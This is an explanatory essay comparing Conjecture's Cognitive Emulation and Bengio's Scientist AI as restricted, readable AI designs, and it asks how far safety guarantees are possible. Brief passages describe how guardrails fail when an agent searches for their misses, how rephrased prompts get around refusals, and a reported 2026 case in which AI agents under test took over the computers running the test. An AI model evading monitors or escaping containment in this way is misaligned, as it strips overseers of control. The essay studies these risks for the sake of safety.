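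An amateur chess player raised a related difficulty soon after the proposal appeared. He looks a few moves ahead, but no further than he did as a beginner. He improved by developing a feeling for good moves and positions through practice, and he mostly can't explain it. He thought AlphaZero's combination of a network and a search was very similar to his own thinking. If he's right, a system that is good at chess for human reasons will contain a large piece of Magic, because people do. Conjecture could still put the intuition in one module and make the rest readable, but most of the skill would then come from the module nobody understands.

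### What Conjecture built

In December 2024, Conjecture published a five-stage roadmap for what it called cognitive software. The last stage was emulating human reasoning.

The first two produced tools that outsiders could try. One was Tactics, an online service for writing and running small programs that call a language model. The other was CTAC, a programming language that borrowed ideas from software that helps mathematicians write proofs. In such software, a program can try a step and undo all its effects if it fails. Conjecture wanted the same control over a language model's steps, and described CTAC as an early proof of concept.

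The third stage was to combine many small programs and still keep track of them. The example was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them in later ones. People could read what it had learned, since each skill was a piece of code. But along with sensible programs for crafting a chest or mining coal, Voyager wrote a program for catching exactly five fish safely and a second version of its program for mining five pieces of coal. A library of thousands of such programs would be hard to understand, even if each one were short and clear.

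For the fourth stage, Conjecture hoped to teach models one fact at a time and check what they concluded from each. Ideally it would have started with a model that had learned patterns of reasoning but no facts. It couldn't afford to train one, so it experimented with adjusting existing models.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on superintelligence. Conjecture had produced tools for building readable systems, but no public example of a system that reasoned like a person across a wide range of tasks. That is disappointing, but it is weak evidence about whether the idea could work. In 2023 one critic with a background in neuroscience had estimated that the project would need hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and Conjecture had far less.

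### The case against Cognitive Emulation

From the beginning, readers complained that Conjecture had described a goal without a method for reaching it. Conjecture said it was withholding technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it also meant that outsiders couldn't check how much of a method Conjecture had. The 2024 roadmap was far more specific about the tools than about how human reasoning works, which it left for later.

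Others pointed out that the plan resembled what AI researchers had tried before deep learning, with poor results, and that building a human-level system under extra restrictions must be harder than building one without them. A defender replied that in the race to sequence the human genome, a competitor started years after the public project, used a different technique, and finished at about the same time. The comparison isn't very encouraging for Conjecture, because the competitor's technique had already worked on smaller genomes, whereas nobody had a small but capable Cognitive Emulation to scale up.

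A more serious objection is that builders tend to give up readability for performance. Suppose a team has a readable procedure that handles 80% of cases and finds that a large network handles 95%. The team will be tempted to use the network instead, then replace the next procedure too, until the readable parts only pass messages between networks. Leahy answered that such a team has stopped following the method, and that the choice is more political than technical. His critic thought this put too much weight on politics, given how vague the line between readable and unreadable is and how much companies gain by crossing it.

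If Conjecture had succeeded, someone else could have copied the design and removed its limits. Leahy accepted this, and said in a 2023 interview that making such a system superhuman would probably only require changing some variables. He imagined working closely with governments to keep the system secure.

A system that reasons at a human level may still exceed human limits, even if its design never changes. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would do more than 2,700 years of one person's work in a day. A single copy at normal speed would stay within human limits, but hiring a person would provide the same thing. The system is useful largely because it can be copied and sped up, so Conjecture would have needed to limit what the whole group could do, as well as what each copy could do.

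### Safety from a limited role

In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, and his colleagues proposed a different kind of restricted system called Scientist AI. It would explain and predict but have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. They did not object to using a large trained network, and expected more computation to make its answers more accurate and therefore safer. Conjecture, by contrast, saw more computation inside a black box as a source of danger.

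Scientist AI would have two parts, one that proposes theories to explain the data and another that answers questions by weighing those theories. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its author might have, even when the author is mistaken or lying. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why the text was written. For example, someone might write "this drug is harmless" because it is harmless or because they sell it.

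Bengio and his colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm,

*P*(harm) = Σ *P*(theory | data) · *P*(harm | theory, action)

and people would block any action above some limit. Suppose it gives 90% probability to a theory on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to a theory on which the chance is 30%. The weighted total is about 3.1%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, although a system that trusted only its favourite theory would have let it through.

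Scientist AI could write its theories as statements that people can read, which would help them check its answers. But most of its safety is supposed to come from its role and its honesty about uncertainty. So if performance depends on messy mechanisms, training can still find them, and Scientist AI needn't have the performance gap that a cleaned-up design would have.

A restricted role is easy to undo, though. Someone can write a short program that queries the system for the action that would best achieve a goal, carries it out, and repeats. The program and the predictor together form an agent, even if the predictor alone isn't one. Predictions can also affect the outcomes they predict, as when a forecast that a bank will fail causes customers to withdraw their money. One possible remedy is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

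As a guardrail, the system also has to cope with an agent that searches for its mistakes. Say it misses one harmful action in a thousand. If an agent can try a thousand different harmful actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An accurate average is therefore not enough. The guardrail has to be accurate about the particular actions that a capable agent would find.

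In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea with about $30 million from donors. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. By then LawZero had explained its reasoning and hired researchers, but it hadn't shown a Scientist AI that could match a leading language model.

### Would clean parts bring guarantees?

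Conjecture and Bengio both hoped for something stronger than good test results. But in his 2005 message to Yudkowsky, Loosemore wrote that if the AI systems that work turn out to be complex in his sense, absolute guarantees that they will be friendly to people are impossible and looking for them is a waste of time. He left room for "other indications" of friendliness but didn't say what they might be.

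The conclusion is too strong, because people can sometimes prove a limit on a system they can't predict, as with the program that searches for primes. Even the Game of Life has such a limit. Each cell responds only to its neighbours, so nothing can affect a cell 1,000 squares away in fewer than 1,000 steps. This holds for every pattern, and we can prove it without knowing what any of them does.

Aircraft engineers have worked in a similar position for a century, because they can't derive turbulent flow from the equations that govern it. OpenAI claimed a major result about one of these equations in September 2026, but according to a post collected on Planet Musings, it described the equation's solutions and was far from an understanding of turbulence. Engineers instead estimate the greatest load a wing should ever meet and require the wing to survive one and a half times as much. In 1995,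 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154% of that load.

One test like this covers many cases, because a wing that holds at 150% will almost certainly hold at 120%. Prompts have no such order, so a language model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone rephrases it. Passing one test is therefore much weaker evidence about the untested cases. Unlike the air load on a wing, people's attacks on AI systems are deliberately aimed at weak points, and an AI system may itself look for weaknesses in the software meant to contain it. Christiano and Wiblin discuss a 2026 case in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test.

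If tests are the only evidence, they also have to be very numerous. Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is then below about

3 / *n*

A common target for the most critical aircraft functions is less than one failure in a billion hours. To show that a system meets this target, someone would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA made this argument about software in 1993. The test conditions would also have to resemble real use.

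Engineers get around this partly by reasoning about the design, and clean parts make that easier. If two backups each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But readable parts don't ensure that failures are independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The code was ordinary and readable, but the programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

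A system made of readable parts can still be impossible to predict if the parts affect one another too freely. Conjecture's roadmap retells a former employee's story about Oracle's database, which has millions of lines of code and thousands of settings that interact in undocumented ways. People wrote every line, and someone could presumably explain most of them, but nobody understands the whole, so after every small change the programmers run millions of tests and repair whatever broke. Conjecture used the story to warn about neural networks, arguing that AI developers are worse off because they have no code to read at all.

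Readability isn't necessary for a guarantee either. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check small neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. It proved, for example, that one network would never give a certain kind of wrong advice whenever the other aircraft was within a specified range of positions and speeds, without anyone having to explain the network's weights. But each network had only 300 units, and the researchers could state exactly what counted as wrong advice. Nobody can define "harm" that exactly for a system that writes letters or runs a business.

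Loosemore was probably right that nobody could guarantee that an AI would be friendly in general, but complexity isn't the only obstacle. Even a designer who could predict everything a system did would need a definition of friendly behaviour to check the predictions against. Narrower guarantees are more promising. Builders can limit which files a program can open or how much money it can spend, and the limit holds whatever the program does, as long as the software enforcing it works. That is hard to ensure when the program can find flaws in software.

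A weaker system can also serve as a safe backup for a stronger one, an arrangement the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A complicated controller runs the system within a known safe region, and a simple, well-understood controller takes over before the system leaves that region. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a simpler backup based on the older 747. Passengers get most of the performance of the sophisticated software and some of the reliability of the backup. This works because engineers know which combinations of speed and angle are safe. No one can yet define such a region for an AI agent doing office work or research, and a backup can't reverse some harmful actions, such as sending a secret.

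### When a weaker system is good enough

Whether the loss of performance is acceptable depends mostly on what a failure costs. Let *V* be the value of one use of the stronger system, *q* its chance of a serious failure, and *D* the damage from that failure. With *V*′ and *q*′ for the readable system, the readable one is the better choice if

(*q* − *q*′) · *D* > *V* − *V*′

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the stronger system is worth $1.00 per use and fails seriously once in 10,000 uses, while the readable one is worth $0.80 and fails seriously once in 100,000. The readable system is then better whenever a serious failure costs more than about $2,200. It would be a good choice for setting drug doses but a poor one for recommending films.

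The case for building a readable but weaker system assumes that it fails less often, which users would need to measure. A weaker system makes more ordinary mistakes. If it misses more cancers, being able to see why may not make up for the missed diagnoses, though doctors might correct some of its errors before they affect a patient.

A readable but weaker system may be good enough for routine jobs. A program that already sorts invoices correctly can't gain much from greater intelligence, and its owner may prefer one that an auditor can follow. A readable system may also be preferable for decisions that someone has to justify, such as refusing a loan. A slightly weaker system could check a stronger one's work, since checking is often easier than doing, but it may miss errors that only the stronger system could recognise.

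Performance is decisive when the reward depends on being better than someone else. A chess engine with a hand-written evaluation still beats every human player, which is enough for someone who wants to practise. In a tournament against an engine 130 Elo points stronger, it would lose nearly every match of reasonable length. Financial trading, war and defence against hackers are more like the tournament. If a company protects its network with a weaker system, attackers can still use a stronger one.

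AI companies compete with each other in the same way, and the margins are small. In October 2026, Zvi reported in his AI newsletter, *AI #192*, that Google had announced a new model only two weeks after its predecessor, and that the new model led a revised index of AI ability. A few weeks later, in *AI #195*, he described new models from OpenAI and Anthropic that tied on one index and were three points apart on another. Training a sparse, readable model currently takes at least a hundred times as much computation as training an equally capable ordinary one. If the leading companies' effective computation grows tenfold a year (an illustrative figure), a company that trained sparse, readable models instead would be about two years behind.

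A company that built the readable system would also bear the whole loss of performance, while much of the damage from an unreadable system falls on other people. So it could be rational for the company to build the unreadable system even when the readable one would be better overall. Making companies pay for the damage they cause would bring their interests closer to everyone else's, except in disasters too large for any company to pay for.

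A limit that applied to all companies would remove the competitive disadvantage of building a readable but weaker system. Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have better security and oversight. A slower pace would also give readable designs more time to catch up. But a rule requiring readability would need a test that inspectors could apply. Without one, companies could comply by building modules that have sensible names but pass unreadable information to each other, as units in Anthropic's SoLU models did without anyone intending it.
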